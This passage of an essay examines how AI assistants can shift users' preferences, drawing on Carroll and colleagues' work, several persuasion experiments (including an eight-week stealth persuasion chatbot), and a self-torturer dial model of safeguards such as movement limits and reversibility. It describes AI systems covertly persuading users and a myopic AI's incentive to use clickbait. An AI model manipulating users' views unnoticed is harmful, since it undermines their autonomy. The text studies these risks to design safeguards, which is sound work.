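Using a person's initial preferences can lock them into views they would otherwise have outgrown, although it looks safer. It can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

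We can't tell from the model which Bob is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. If Bob had dreaded exercise and come to love it, many people would think the later Bob was right. They compare eight objectives and find that each can either cause undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be useful.

Planning only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. It rules out long campaigns to change someone, and it would prevent Bob's conversion, which brings a benefit only from the third step. But clickbait can bring a benefit immediately and reduce a user's trust later, so an AI that ignores the future has a strong reason to use it.

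### How much conversations with AI move people

Recent experiments suggest that an assistant can shift people's priorities without recommending anything. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults give written advice on other people's dilemmas. Before advising on one dilemma, some participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while others read a fixed AI-written text. The researchers told the chatbots to support the participants' reasoning without advocating any value or course of action. Those who chatted gave personal interests more priority over social ones than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma. Even a shift this brief matters if the assistant carries out an irreversible step before the shift fades.

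The wording of a question can also affect people's answers, and developers may choose it for that purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment on whether a question can bring people's answers closer to the model of preference that a learning method assumes. The researchers used "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to get people to judge two paths only by what happened on them, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to get them to judge the quality of the decisions.

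The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if below. Average ratings of the acts first rated above 5 fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of those first rated below 5 rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed something else, so they probably didn't notice its influence.

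The study is small. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people give them again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The control ratings can't rule it out alone, because they started near the middle.

The largest test of slow persuasion found very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had 3,160 people use a chatbot they built for eight weeks, after a month to get used to it. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the effect was growing. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation,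 which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote, the two effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points.

This is reassuring about chatbots that try to slip politics into everyday conversation. Only 60 per cent of the people in the stealth group had any conversation that mentioned a basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Even if the whole effect came from those people, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person. But an assistant that manages a dial or a settlement doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up, because it has to ask the user about it at every step.

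Persuasion can also build up within a single conversation. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people reported how far they accepted an AI's case after each of five turns. In the condition where they watched another AI agent give in, their acceptance jumped at that point. In the control condition, acceptance rose more gradually. By the late turns it had risen significantly since the first, but the differences between one late turn and the next were not statistically significant. Someone who compared the latest turn only with the one before it would have missed the change, much as the self-torturer does.

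None of these experiments led people through a long series of small choices in which each yes became the starting point for the next question. We still don't know how far an assistant could lead someone this way.

### Three safeguards on a short dial

Suppose the self-torturer's dial has only the settings 0 to 10, and he prefers the higher of two settings when they are one or two steps apart and the lower when they are further apart. An assistant that asks only about the next setting will take him to 10, although he prefers every setting from 0 to 7 over 10.

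Showing him the whole series helps, but where he stops then depends on settings he will never reach. Suppose the dial goes up to 10 and the offers end as soon as he refuses one. At 8 or 9 he would go on to 10. At 7 he would refuse, because going on would take him three steps up to 10. At 4 he would refuse for the same reason, knowing that going on would take him to 7, and at 1 he would refuse because going on would take him to 4. So he accepts one advance and stops. If the dial went up to 11, he would stop at 2, and if it went up to 12, he would refuse the first offer.

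A designer could instead have the assistant ask about the destination at the start, limit how far it moves him in total, or keep every step reversible.

| What the assistant does | Where the man ends up |
|---|---|
| Asks only about the next setting | 10 |
| Also asks whether he prefers each new setting to 0 | 2 |
| Never goes more than 3 settings from 0 | 3 |
| Lets him go back one setting at a time | 10 |
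| Lets him go straight back to 0 at any point | Circles between 0 and 3 |

If the assistant asks him at the start about its plan, he will say no to going to 10 but yes to going to 2. An assistant that moves one step at a time without a plan has no final setting to ask about, so it has to compare each new setting with 0 as it goes, which takes only one more question per step.

The limit on total movement works even if he can't picture the far end, but it doesn't depend on how he ranks the settings. A limit of 3 lets him reach a setting he ranks below 0, and it would stop him just as early on a dial where he liked every setting better than the last. Both safeguards also need a fixed starting point. If the assistant treated his latest setting as a new start, it could take him to 2, then 4, and so on up to 10, with his approval each time.

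Letting him reverse his steps doesn't rule out any setting, so it helps only if he wants to go back. If he can go back only one setting at a time, he never will, because he prefers 10 to 9, and likewise at every other step. If he can jump straight to 0, he does so when he reaches 3, but then he prefers 1 to 0 and starts again. If each trip carries a fee, he becomes a money pump, losing money every time he returns to 0.

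But if he gets used to the pain and comes to prefer 10 to 0, a way back won't protect him, because he won't use it, just as the converted Bob wouldn't ask for his old views back. Following the answer he gave at the start would have stopped the series, but it gives his earlier self full control, which risks the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe. That answer may also be an imperfect record of what he wanted at the time. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the preferences people show in conversations with language models differ from those they stated beforehand in a survey.

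A limit on movement could apply to the person's views as well as to the dial. A limit of 0.1 standard deviations would have allowed Velez and colleagues' eight weeks of stealth persuasion but not their single open conversation. To enforce it, an assistant would have to keep measuring the person's views, perhaps by repeatedly asking about their beliefs during the conversation, as in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). Changes this small are detectable in averages over thousands of people, but one person's answers would vary too much to reveal them.

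People also change on their own, so Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's preferences would have developed without the AI. Their strictest rule allows no influence, so in most of their examples the AI can only do nothing. They also propose allowing influence if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would find the result at least as good as inaction. That would let a tutor teach a willing student, but in Bob's case it again permits only inaction.

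Inaction isn't always neutral, however. When the woman who wanted to eat healthily asks the assistant to order fast food, her request conflicts with her earlier preference. If the assistant does nothing, she doesn't get the food, so it has favored her earlier preference over her current one.
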